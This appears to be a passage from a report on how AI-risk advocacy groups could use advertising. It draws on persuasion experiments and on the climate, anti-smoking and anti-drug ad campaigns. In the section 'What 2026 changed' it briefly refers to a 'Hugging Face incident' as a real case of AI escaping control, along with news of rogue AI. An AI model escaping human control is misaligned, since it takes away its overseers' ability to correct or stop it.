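Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, an emergency off switch and stricter export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If this holds more widely, a sponsor who wants those policies doesn't need to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe, except perhaps to make them care more about the issue. Conservatives also responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation", since they distrust bureaucracy.

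The table lists the tests in order of how much they can prove about persuasion.

| Message tested | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk headlines, 2024 | 10,800 in three experiments | People who saw no headlines | Belief that AI can cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale in two experiments |
| Frightening, hopeful and mixed articles | 1,200 | People who read none of them | "Extremely high" risk chosen by 9% after the frightening article, 2% without an article |
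| "Doomsday" packet, 2026 | 97 | Their earlier answers, and readers of neutral packets | View of AI's effect on society down 0.4 on a five-point scale |
| Ten articles and videos, 2023 | 500 | Their earlier answers | Estimated chance of extinction up from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Harvard talk, 2026 | 89 | Their earlier answers | Average estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Four short texts | 100 | Nothing | 79% said they were more concerned |
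| Eighteen messages, 2025 | 1,063 | Each other | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Dial-test scripts, 2026 | A few small groups | An earlier script | No figures |

### Extinction or everyday harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns should not lead with extinction, for three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid the message or cling to what they already believed. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And people pay most attention to what touches their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. As further evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues point out that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and that few people searched Google for "AI regulation" until the press covered suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

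They want campaigns to start with jobs, children and relationships, then turn the public's anger into support for independent audits, safety testing and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that lawmakers might only set age limits for chatbots.

The experiments contradict the strongest part of this argument, that people automatically shut out messages about their own death. The existential headlines and the frightening article both raised perceived risk. Johanna's frightening article also made readers slightly more likely to say they would look for more information and talk about the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological barriers apply to AI.

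Their narrower claim, that everyday harms get more people to act, could still be right, but none of these studies tested it by randomly assigning people to a message about extinction or one about jobs and then counting letters to Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues do report one discouraging sign for the jobs theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

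Campaigns may also be able to make a remote danger feel personal without changing the subject. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. The stories were about cuts to science funding in one experiment, with 1,007 people, and a cyberattack on satellites in another, with 894. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the two risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But support for related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding, a more polarizing subject. Neither experiment was about AI risk. Television ads can't use this method, but a chatbot like the one AIGSI and AISGF advertise on Reddit might be able to.

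One reason to state extinction risk plainly is that worry about jobs gives people little reason to prohibit superintelligence, so a group that wants a prohibition has to explain what it is afraid of. Wilson adds that most sceptics have never understood the argument for extinction risk, rather than having rejected it. In a 2023 survey that Wilson cites, 67% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about it little or not at all. An ad could explain why people who expect AI to become more intelligent than them should worry about it. And if Hoes and Gilardi are right, talking about extinction does very little to weaken campaigns on present harms.

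The public already seems receptive to warnings about AI. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, 69% expected superintelligent AI to be harmful and 17% expected it to be beneficial. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses that question as science fiction. It is just as critical of an ad script Blue Rose had tested, which said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF found no credible basis for the figure. So a warning about everyday harms can also lose credibility, and a prediction with a five-year deadline may be easier to disprove than one about superintelligence.

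People who accept warnings about AI risk may still not want a ban. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. When they had to choose, 66% preferred binding standards and 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI. 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An ad can warn of extinction and ask for an off switch, although a group like MIRI would consider that far too little.

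### What 2026 changed

The evidence that public concern about existential risk is growing has strengthened since November 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of it. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks about 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The samples are rough, but chance alone would rarely produce a rise of ten points. AI also rose among national priorities in Navigator Research's polls.

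These trends count against the idea that most people cannot take in a warning about extinction, but they don't show that ads or open letters were responsible. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's news about rogue AI raised awareness. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly say this supports their argument that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. News about jobs, data centers and children also continued all year, so nobody can say how much of AI's rise among voters' priorities came from fear of losing control of it.

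The Hugging Face incident has made the two sides harder to tell apart. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion although it was about mass death because viewers already knew about Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. The incident is a very small precedent by comparison, but it gives campaigns a real case of AI escaping control to describe in ads, so viewers don't have to imagine one.

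A sponsor could settle much of the dispute with one experiment. It would make three ads with the same request: one about jobs, one about extinction alone, and one that leads from the incident to extinction. Each ad would go to a random group of about 10,000 people, with a fourth group as a control. The sponsor would measure support for the law and the priority people give AI, repeat both questions a month later, and offer everyone a link for writing to their representative. Comparing the number of letters from each group would show whether the message people rank highest also gets the most people to act.

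## What did Al Gore's $300 million climate campaign achieve?

In 2008, former US vice president Al Gore's nonprofit, the Alliance for Climate Protection, announced a three-year, $300 million campaign called "We" (short for "We Can Solve It"). It aimed to recruit 10 million people who would press for laws to cut greenhouse gases. Experiments on headlines and short scripts can't show what happens when a group advertises for years, as this one planned to, on an issue that divides the political parties.

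Gore believed that politicians in both parties would stay timid "until there is a change in the public's sense of urgency", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gore Starts $300-Million Advocacy Campaign* (2008) reported. Many AI-risk groups now reason the same way. Gore also wanted one large campaign because every environmental group was using climate change in its own fundraising appeals, and he thought the message was getting lost.

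The first television ad compared the fight against global warming to the Normandy landings and the civil rights movement. The next ads paired political opponents, such as the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich (SourceWatch, *Alliance for Climate Protection*). Later in 2008 the ads showed Americans building a wind turbine and called on politicians to "repower America" with 100% clean electricity within ten years. By 2009 they directed viewers to a Repower America website to sign up for news and alerts. Time noted that the campaign avoided predictions of catastrophe and focused on solutions.

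The paired ads were meant to show viewers that climate change was not a partisan issue. This approach only works if both speakers keep supporting the cause, and within months Gingrich was campaigning for almost unlimited oil drilling. The idea was still reasonable, since speakers whom conservatives trust shifted Republicans' beliefs in the later experiment by Goldberg and colleagues.

### How much the Alliance spent

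When the campaign launched, people involved in it said they had already raised about half of the $300 million. The best account of what followed is *Climate Shift* (Nisbet, 2011), a report on the money behind the climate debate. Its 2008 figures for the Alliance come from tax filings, and most of its 2009 figures come from the Alliance itself. The figures include the Alliance's sister organisation, the Climate Protection Action Fund.

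| | 2008 | 2009 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | $88 million | $27 million | $115 million |
| Spent on everything | $67 million | $48 million | $115 million |
| Spent on advertising | Not reported | $34 million | Not known |

To reach $300 million, the Alliance would have needed to spend $185 million in 2010, far more than in the first two years combined. Nisbet had no figures for 2010, but the Alliance was shrinking soon afterwards. InfluenceWatch's *Climate Reality Project*, a critical profile under the group's later name, cites a BuzzFeed report that the Alliance had more than 300 employees in 2009 and 30 by 2013. Its revenue in 2013 was $6.1 million, according to ProPublica's *The Alliance For Climate Protection*.

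The $34 million spent on ads in 2009 was a lot for a nonprofit but not for a national campaign. At an illustrative $20 per thousand impressions, it would buy 1.7 billion impressions, which is about seven for each of the roughly 230 million American adults, or one every seven weeks. Even if an ad's effect faded slowly, with a half-life of 30 days, two-thirds of it would be gone before the next ad appeared. By comparison, Acronym's target group in 2020 saw hundreds of online ads per person.

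### Sign-ups and opinion

An early test of the first ad was discouraging. When the polling firm Rasmussen showed it to Democrats, Republicans and independents, their reactions differed sharply by party. Olopade, writing in The New Republic, concluded that the campaign would need prominent Republican converts. The test recorded people's reactions as they watched, not whether the ad changed their minds.

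The campaign had 1.5 million sign-ups by September 2008 and 2.5 million by the end of 2009, a quarter of its target. If the Alliance's $115 million bought only sign-ups, each cost $46. If the people who signed up were spread evenly, there would be about 5,700 in each House district, and calls from a tenth of them would overwhelm any congressional office. However, they had only agreed to receive news and alerts.

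Public concern about global warming had begun to fall before the first ad ran. *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol's (2013) study of why climate legislation failed, cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in March 2004 to 41% in March 2007. It also cites a quarterly index by the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins that combines questions from many pollsters. The index peaked in mid-2007, then dropped quickly and kept falling through 2008. In 2010 polls, more Americans thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated than at any time since 1997. Nisbet was still trying to explain the decline in 2011.

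The ads therefore didn't start the decline or visibly reverse it, but they may have slowed it. If, to use invented figures, concern fell by 10 points but would have fallen by 12 without the ads, the campaign would have kept more than 4 million adults concerned, even though every national poll would still have shown a drop.

Other events around the same time may also explain the changes in public concern. Nisbet gives most weight to the economy, because concern peaked when unemployment was at its lowest for a decade and fell as people lost their jobs. Brulle and colleagues found that the economy had only a modest effect and that party conflict mattered most. Concern rose when Democratic politicians warned about the climate, and fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills. Skocpol adds that Fox News began presenting climate science as a hoax in February 2007.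 All of this evidence is observational, but concern began to fall months before the recession started, which favours the party explanation.

Gore may have widened the party divide. Nisbet points out that Gore attacked Republicans and campaigned for Democrats while also being the best-known advocate for climate action. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of him fell from 58% in 2006 and 2007 to 44% by 2010. In Zaller's model, a Republican who knew that an ad came from Gore had a clear signal to resist it.

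Opponents were advertising too. In 2008 the American Petroleum Institute spent $75.2 million on public relations and advertising, and the main coal industry group spent nearly $40 million on advertising and outreach, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *IRS Disclosures Show Extent of Oil and Coal Groups' Outreach*. Together, the two groups spent as much in one year as the Alliance did in two. Gore's announcement also helped the coal group raise money, because it could cite the Alliance's expected spending of $100 million a year to persuade its members to give more. The coal group's advertising budget reached $31 million in 2009, almost as much as the Alliance's.

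The Alliance could have separated its own effect from all this by keeping its ads out of a few dozen randomly chosen media markets. Rick Perry's campaign had let researchers run a similar experiment in Texas two years earlier.

### Who outspent whom on the climate bill?

Environmental groups most wanted a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time, and lets companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, where no Republican supported it, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing it in July 2010. An Obama administration official complained to Politico that environmental groups had spent about $100 million without winning over a single Republican.

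Many environmentalists replied that industry had outspent them. Nisbet disputed this, but Joe Romm, a climate blogger at the Center for American Progress, argued on Grist that Nisbet's own data supported it. Brulle, whom Nisbet had asked to review the report, withdrew before publication and helped Romm reanalyse the figures. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Romm's employer had lobbied for the bill and Nisbet wanted funders to put more money into energy innovation.

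| Spending in 2009 | For the bill | Against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy work (Nisbet) | $394 million | $259 million | Relies partly on guesses about groups' budgets |
| Lobbying, with corporate allies (Nisbet) | $229 million | $272 million | Counts lobbying on every issue |
| Lobbying, environmental groups against oil and gas (Romm) | $22 million | $175 million | Counts all oil and gas lobbying, and none by companies that backed the bill |
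| Advertising (Nisbet) | $48 million | $167 million | Includes ads about health care |

Nisbet's claim that environmentalists spent more rests on the first row, which is the weakest. Many environmental groups report what they spend on climate and energy, but others don't, and neither do the think tanks. Where figures were missing, Nisbet assumed a share of the budget, such as 10% for conservation groups and most think tanks. For the World Wildlife Fund, this came to $22 million. Thomas Webler, a researcher whom Romm quotes, checked the charity's tax return and found that it spent only about $20 million on all public education. The first edition also gave two different totals, $394 million and $335 million, and Time's *Battling Over the Climate War* reported the second.

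The lobbying comparison depends on how corporate allies' spending is counted. Nisbet included the entire lobbying budgets of companies such as General Electric and BP because they belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of businesses and environmental groups that had drafted a cap-and-trade plan. Romm doubted that these companies had spent more than a fraction of this money promoting the bill, and he is surely right. But Romm's preferred ratio of 8 to 1 has a similar fault, since oil companies also lobby about taxes and drilling. Time's reporter asked what the coalition had been for if its corporate members did so little when the bill reached the Senate.

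Both sides accept that opponents bought more advertising, but the ratio was probably lower than Romm's 4 to 1. The opponents' $167 million includes $71 million from the US Chamber of Commerce, much of it for ads about health care. Without the Chamber, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1. Skocpol reports that another coalition, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on ads for climate action during the Senate debate of 2009 and 2010. Adding this would make spending roughly equal, while adding the oil companies' own image advertising would widen the gap again. Brown University (2020) reports that fossil-fuel trade groups spent over 15 times as much on public relations as renewable-energy trade groups from 2008 to 2017, but this comparison leaves out environmental groups, including Gore's.

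Even exact figures would not explain why the bill failed. Nisbet cites a study of nearly 100 policy issues by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which found that the side with less money was no more likely to lose. In California, environmentalists did have more money in November 2010, when they raised at least $25 million against $10.6 million and defeated Proposition 23, a ballot measure that would have suspended the state's climate law, by 61% to 39%. But they also had 3,200 volunteers and made 2.8 million phone calls, so the win can't be credited to ads alone. Defending an existing law at the ballot box is also easier than getting a new one through the Senate.

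### Skocpol's case for local organising

Skocpol thinks Nisbet overstated the environmentalists' resources but was right that they had plenty of money. She thinks the problem was how they used it. Leaders of business and environmental groups negotiated the details of the bill in private while pollsters and advertisers tried to win vague public approval for the idea of acting on climate, and hardly anyone worked on connecting the two efforts.

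The ads rarely named an enemy, and they didn't explain what the bill would do for a family worried about money. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and claimed it would raise each household's energy costs by up to $3,100 a year. In May 2009, only 24% of Americans told Rasmussen they understood what cap and trade meant. People who vaguely favoured climate action had little basis for disputing a specific claim about their energy costs.

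Skocpol compares the climate effort with the campaign for health care reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health reformers had built a national coalition, Health Care for America Now, whose local unions and community groups kept pressing Democrats when the bill nearly died that January. Climate reformers had nothing comparable, although the Alliance had organisers in more than two dozen states. Skocpol says these organisers mostly staged events for the media. About 70% of the Alliance's 2009 spending went on advertising, according to Nisbet, which supports the view that organising came second.

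The comparison makes Skocpol's explanation plausible, but it involves only two bills, and they faced different obstacles. Health reform passed without any Republican votes. The climate bill needed some, because Democrats from coal and oil states were reluctant to support it. Skocpol shows that Republican senators had good reason to fear losing their primaries, because activists from the conservative Tea Party movement were punishing anyone who compromised. A local environmental group could do little about that threat unless it had members who voted in Republican primaries. Better organising might have won over more Democrats and still left the bill short of 60 votes.

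### Lessons for AI-risk campaigns

The bill's failure is poor evidence that issue ads don't persuade people. The ads were infrequent, nobody measured their effect against a comparison group, and the senators whose votes the bill lacked had more to fear from primary voters than from the general public. The case also can't show what $300 million of advertising would have done, because the Alliance never spent that much.

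Gore's campaign gives sponsors a reason to be careful about announcing large budgets. The $300 million figure raised expectations that the Alliance could not meet, and opponents raised money to match a total it never reached. AI companies have far more to spend than the coal industry did, so a safety group that publicises a maximum budget, as the Future of Life Institute did with its $8 million, may face the same problems.

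Skocpol's criticism of the climate ads also fits "Protect What's Human", which asks viewers to support regulating AI without describing a law. This may be enough while no bill is close to passing. Once a bill is close, opponents can attack its terms, and supporters who have only heard the slogan may not recognise the bill as what they agreed with.

Most Republican voters still want AI to slow down, but the history of environmental policy suggests that this apparent advantage may not protect a bill. Skocpol compared Gallup's polls with the League of Conservation Voters' scores of how members of Congress voted. Between 1990 and 2000, the gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points to 63.5 on a 100-point scale, while Democratic and Republican voters stayed within about 10 to 15 points of each other on environmental spending. Republican legislators moved long before their voters,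 under pressure from donors, business lobbies and conservative groups. An AI-risk group that watches only public opinion could miss the same change in Congress.

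## Did the anti-smoking "truth" campaign work, and why?

The effect of "truth", a national campaign against teenage smoking that began in February 2000, was easier to measure than the effect of Gore's climate ads. Researchers could compare places that received many "truth" ads with places that received few, whereas nobody could separate the effect of Gore's ads from everything else that influenced climate opinion.

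Tobacco companies paid for the "truth" campaign through a legal settlement with 46 states. The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation, a nonprofit, which took over an approach Florida had been using since 1998. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programmes, the foundation aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds who were likely to smoke, and marketed "truth" as a brand, much as Nike markets itself. The ads showed rebellious young people confronting the tobacco companies over their marketing and their efforts to hide the dangers of cigarettes, and avoided telling teenagers not to smoke. This gave teenagers a way to rebel against the companies by not smoking. In the best-known ad, "Body Bags", young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the people tobacco killed each day.

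The foundation spent $245 million on television ads between 2000 and 2004, according to RTI International's *truth campaign prevented almost half a million teens from smoking*. RTI is the research institute that carried out most of the evaluations.

### How many teenagers did it keep from smoking?

The share of students in grades 8, 10 and 12 who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Smoking was already falling before the campaign launched, so the national trend can't show how much the ads contributed.

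The ads ran on cable channels, and cable was much more common in some areas than in others, so one national purchase gave some of the country's 210 media markets a heavy dose of ads and others a light one. If the ads worked, smoking should have fallen further where the dose was heavier, a pattern researchers call a dose-response relationship. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, looked for it by matching each market's total exposure to the ads, measured in gross rating points, with a survey of about 50,000 students every spring. They estimated that 19.6% of students would have smoked in 2002 without the ads. By that estimate, the campaign accounted for 1.6 points of the 7.3-point fall in smoking, or about 22%, and for roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

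*The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), a second study, used yearly interviews from 1997 to 2004 to follow 8,904 people who were 12 to 17 at the start. An extra 10,000 gross rating points, or 100 viewings for the average person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of trying a first cigarette. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked, for example, 6.8% started, compared with an estimated 8.5% if the campaign had never run. About 450,000 young people who would otherwise have tried smoking didn't. RTI International puts the cost at $544 for each of them. The cost per regular smoker prevented must be higher, since many people who try a cigarette never take up the habit.

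Holtgrave and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the campaign had also avoided about $1.9 billion in medical costs. According to The Community Guide's *Tobacco*, a review of the economics of anti-smoking campaigns, their calculation starts from the 22% estimate, so it is not further evidence that the ads worked.

### What else could produce the same pattern?

Mowery and Allen point out in *Truth or consequences* that rural areas had less cable television, so young people there saw fewer of the ads, and that they also smoked more than young people elsewhere. Places with more exposure to the ads would therefore have had less smoking even if the ads had no effect.

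Suppose that before the ads begin, 27% of students smoke in a rural market that will get few ads and 24% smoke in a city that will get many. Three years later, the rates are 21% in the rural market and 16% in the city. Smoking fell by 2 points more in the city, so the estimated effect of the ads is 2 points, or less if the city's state also raised its cigarette tax in those years. Comparing only the later rates would give an estimate of 5 points, because it ignores that the city's rate was already 3 points lower.

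In the 2005 study, Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for cigarette prices and tobacco-control spending in each state, for income, education and population in each market, and for each student's background. They had no measure of some other influences, such as school lessons on smoking or local laws against selling tobacco to minors. The timing of the results suggests that the ads did have an effect. In spring 2000, a few months after the launch, the dose of ads made little difference to smoking, and a clear relationship appeared only in 2001. If the relationship had come from a gap in smoking between urban and rural areas that existed before the ads, it should have shown up in both years.

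Cheryl Healton, a co-author of the 2005 study, was president of the foundation that bought the ads. In *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, a 2007 review for the Institute of Medicine, Slater raised concern about the evaluators' closeness to the campaign, but considered the result more credible because Emery and colleagues had found a similar pattern for state-sponsored ads. Their study also controlled for tobacco companies' advertising.

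A randomized test of the campaign was inconclusive. Researchers randomly assigned extra "truth" ads to some of seven communities and surveyed about 35,000 students (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009, *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*). The extra ads raised awareness only modestly, and smoking and attitudes did not differ significantly between communities with and without them. With so few communities, the test would almost certainly have missed an effect of a point or two.

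Davis and colleagues then compared students by how often they remembered seeing the ads. Among students who did not smoke at first, those who remembered the ads best had 25% lower odds of smoking at the end than those who remembered them least. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of markets, because teenagers who dislike cigarettes may also remember anti-smoking ads better.

Evidence that the effect lasts into adulthood is mixed. In *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) looked at students who were about 18 between 2001 and 2015. Those from markets with more "truth" and state ads in the previous year were as likely as others to start smoking in the next year or two. The effect may have worn off, or ads made for schoolchildren may become less effective once people leave home.

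"Truth" probably reduced teenage smoking, though the 22% figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Slater thought the figure was more likely too low than too high, because it ignores differences in how many ads individuals saw within each market. But any remaining difference between city and country would make it too high.

### A billion dollars against drugs

Congress gave the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign $1.225 billion between 1998 and 2004, five times what the foundation spent on television ads for "truth". According to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, the White House drug office used the money to buy ads for 9- to 18-year-olds and their parents. The youth ads taught ways to refuse drugs, warned of the consequences, and told viewers that most young people didn't use drugs. From late 1999 to mid-2004, the average young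 person could have seen 2.5 of these ads a week.

The evaluation cost $42.7 million. Interviewers visited young people at home up to four times, about a year apart, and played them recent ads on a laptop to find out which they had seen. They included some ads that had never aired. 11% claimed to recognise these, compared with 45% for the real ones, so recall was imperfect but useful. The evaluators then compared young people with similar backgrounds who had seen different numbers of ads.

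Most of these comparisons showed no effect, and the few clear results for young people were mostly unfavorable. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, found that young people who saw more ads in the third round of interviews were more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. They concluded that the campaign probably did no good and may have done harm. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the margin of error for starting marijuana just reaches zero, and a study that makes many comparisons will produce a few bad results by chance. Scheier (2011) reported positive effects from the campaign.

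Hornik and others who worked on the official evaluation, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, suggested a reason for the possible harm. Young people who saw more of the ads were more likely to believe that other kids used marijuana regularly. A teenager who sees a warning several times a week may reasonably conclude that the problem is common, even if the ad says the opposite.

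The campaign looked successful by the measures that many sponsors use. Over time, young people remembered more of the ads and liked them better. Teenage marijuana use also fell after 2002, and the drug office gave the campaign some of the credit. But GAO notes that one of the national surveys showed use falling before the campaign's main phase began.

### "Tips From Former Smokers"

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched "Tips From Former Smokers" in 2012, an ad campaign aimed at adults who already smoked. The ads showed the damage smoking had done to real people and told viewers where to get help quitting.

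*Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) credits the CDC's Tips campaign with 16.4 million attempts to quit by 2018 and about 1 million quits that lasted at least six months, or about one for every 16 attempts. Several of the researchers worked for the CDC. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) also found a link between the ads and quit attempts in a separate federal health survey. The count of lasting quits is less direct. *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2018) calculated an earlier estimate, 522,000 by 2015, from the relationship between the dose of ads and attempts to quit.

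### Why did the tobacco ads do better?

The table adds the Future of Life Institute's campaign for comparison.

| | "truth" | Anti-drug campaign | "Tips" | "Protect What's Human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Teenagers likely to smoke | Ages 9 to 18, and parents | Adult smokers | Adults in five states |
| Message | Tobacco companies deceive people | Refuse drugs | Smoking made these people ill | AI threatens work and relationships |
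| Outcome sought | Not starting to smoke | Not starting to use drugs | Quitting | Support for regulation |
| Help from outside the ads | Cigarette taxes, state programmes | School and community programmes | Services for people who want to quit | No specific law yet |
| Estimated result | Less smoking | No benefit | More quitting | Unknown |

The anti-drug campaign failed despite heavy, sustained advertising. ASPIRE Aotearoa (2022), a New Zealand tobacco research centre, recommends 1,200 gross rating points a quarter when a campaign starts and 800 a quarter after that. At 2.5 ads a week, the anti-drug campaign delivered about 3,250 a quarter for nearly five years. Heavy, sustained advertising may still be necessary. Florida ended its own "truth" campaign after 2001. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that smoking there was still falling in 2004 but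 had risen by 2006 among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so something else may have caused the rise.

The message is a more promising explanation. While "truth" attacked the tobacco companies, Philip Morris ran its own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", in which well-behaved teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. Students who remembered those ads best had 76% higher odds of developing an intention to smoke soon, although they were no more likely to start. Slater argues that memory alone can't explain the benefit from "truth", since the same method gave the opposite result for Philip Morris. The anti-drug office later switched to ads called "Above the Influence", which presented refusing marijuana as a form of independence. A study quoted by Drug Policy Facts linked those ads with less marijuana use. Teenagers seem to respond better when an ad lets them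 feel independent than when it tells them how to behave.

Anti-smoking ads can also work without attacking the industry. Slater describes two experiments with California students in which ads criticising tobacco companies had no significant effect on intentions to smoke. In one of the experiments, true stories about the harm smoking had done cut those intentions by 35%. California had been running ads against the industry for years, so the students may have been tired of them. "Tips" also relied on true stories about illness. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (2017), Farrelly, Duke and colleagues linked a federal campaign about the harms of smoking to fewer teenagers starting.

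Choosing the right audience may matter less than the foundation expected. Davis and colleagues found that "truth" strengthened anti-smoking beliefs about as much among teenagers unlikely to smoke as among those at risk. But GAO cites a study of two communities in Kentucky and Tennessee, which found that later anti-drug ads reduced marijuana use among teenagers who sought out risk and excitement.

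Ads also seem to work better when combined with other measures. In South Dakota, researchers randomly assigned 45 high schools to different drug-prevention lessons or none. Marijuana use was lower among students who had both the most intensive lessons and weekly exposure to the national ads, but neither had much effect alone. California combined its anti-smoking ads with a higher cigarette tax. Adult smoking there fell about twice as fast as in the rest of the country from 1989 to 1993, though it is unknown how much of that came from the ads.

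### What carries over to AI-risk ads?

When an ad keeps a teenager from starting to smoke, that teenager benefits regardless of what anyone else does. The "truth" campaign therefore helped 300,000 people by lowering the smoking rate by 1.6 percentage points, whereas a 1.6-point rise in support for an AI law might have no effect on whether it passes.

Anti-smoking ads also need to cover only a limited period, because most smokers start before they turn 21. Even if an ad's effect lasts only while it is on the air, it can do permanent good by getting a teenager through those years. There is no similar age after which a person's support for an AI law is likely to last.

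AI-risk groups have bought much less exposure than these guidelines recommend. The Future of Life Institute's ads in North Carolina got an estimated seven viewings per adult, or 700 gross rating points, little more than half of what ASPIRE Aotearoa recommends for the first three months alone. The centre also expects a campaign to need 6 to 12 months to influence attitudes. "Truth" could afford repetition because its audience was small. At $20 per thousand impressions, showing ads 100 times to each of about 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17 would cost $50 million. Doing the same for all 265 million adults would cost $530 million.

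Evaluators of "truth" also had a large survey that began before the ads and asked the same question about smoking every year. An AI-risk group could do the same by paying for a poll in dozens of media markets before its ads began and repeating it afterwards. Choosing at random which markets see the most ads would remove the problem of urban-rural differences, which complicates the "truth" results.

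MIRI's "Do not accept" most resembles "truth" in its attack on the industry. "Truth" ads used tobacco companies' own past statements against them, and "Do not accept" does much the same with AI companies' broken commitments. Such ads can probably increase distrust. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* summarises a study in which young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the tobacco industry had 60% higher odds of believing that cigarette companies lie. But "truth" could point to people cigarettes had already killed, while MIRI is warning of deaths that haven't happened.

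It is also unclear whether distrust of an industry leads people to support laws against it. Slater thought anti-smoking ads probably made tobacco control a higher public priority, but found that researchers had hardly studied the ads' effect on opinion about tobacco policy. The evaluations of "truth" measured smoking because the foundation wanted to reduce it, so they provide little evidence about support for laws, the outcome AI-risk groups care about most.

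## Can ads move legislators without moving the public?

A campaign for an AI law may not have to change the views of millions of people if it can change the votes of a few hundred legislators. The anti-smoking campaign "Truth" had to persuade teenagers themselves, because each one decided separately whether to smoke.

An issue ad can affect a legislator in three ways. The most familiar is through constituents, some of whom write or call after an ad tells them about a bill. The New Jersey Election Law Enforcement Commission (2019) describes issue advertising as a way to reinforce what citizens already think and invite them to tell their representatives.

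An ad can also work as a signal to legislators. A group that spends $500,000 on ads about a bill in one district shows that it has money and cares about the issue. The representative may wonder what the group will spend before the next election.

Finally, an ad may change what legislators believe about voters. A senator who keeps seeing ads about AI may conclude that the public is worried, even if the ads have changed nobody's mind. This could be one reason to advertise in Washington, even though the city has no voting member of Congress. *Lobbying, Inside and Out* (Wolton 2016) cites an estimate that issue ads in the Washington area cost more than $400 million in 2003 and 2004.

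### How the threat of an ad can change a bill

Wolton's paper is mainly a mathematical model of advertising as a threat. A legislator writes a bill that one group opposes and another supports. If the opponents advertise, the bill may fail, and the legislator has to spend effort defending it. The supporters can reduce that effort by advertising too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that current law counts as 0 and the strongest version of the bill as 1. Once the opponents advertise, a bill that the legislator defends has a 60% chance of passing. Ads against a bill of strength b therefore lower its expected strength from b to 0.6b, a gain of 0.4b for the opponents. If the ads cost them the equivalent of 0.18, they will buy them only when

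0.4b > 0.18, or b > 0.45

The legislator can write a bill of strength 0.45 and face no ads, or write the full bill and fight for it. If fighting for the full bill alone lowers its value to the legislator by 0.2, it is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the legislator prefers the weaker bill at 0.45. If a friendly group's ads would reduce that loss to 0.1, the full bill is worth 0.5 and the legislator writes it.

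Without that friendly group, the opponents get a bill less than half as strong and never buy an ad. In this example, the legislator knows how much the opponents are willing to spend. In Wolton's full model, the legislator has to guess, and opponents may lobby directly to show that they are strong. Wolton concludes that opponents advertise only after failing to get the bill they wanted, so their ad spending is a sign of weak influence. Supporters' ad spending is a sign of strong influence, because a legislator writes a bolder bill only when expecting their help.

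The model assumes that ads can defeat a bill, so it can't be evidence that they do.

### "Harry and Louise"

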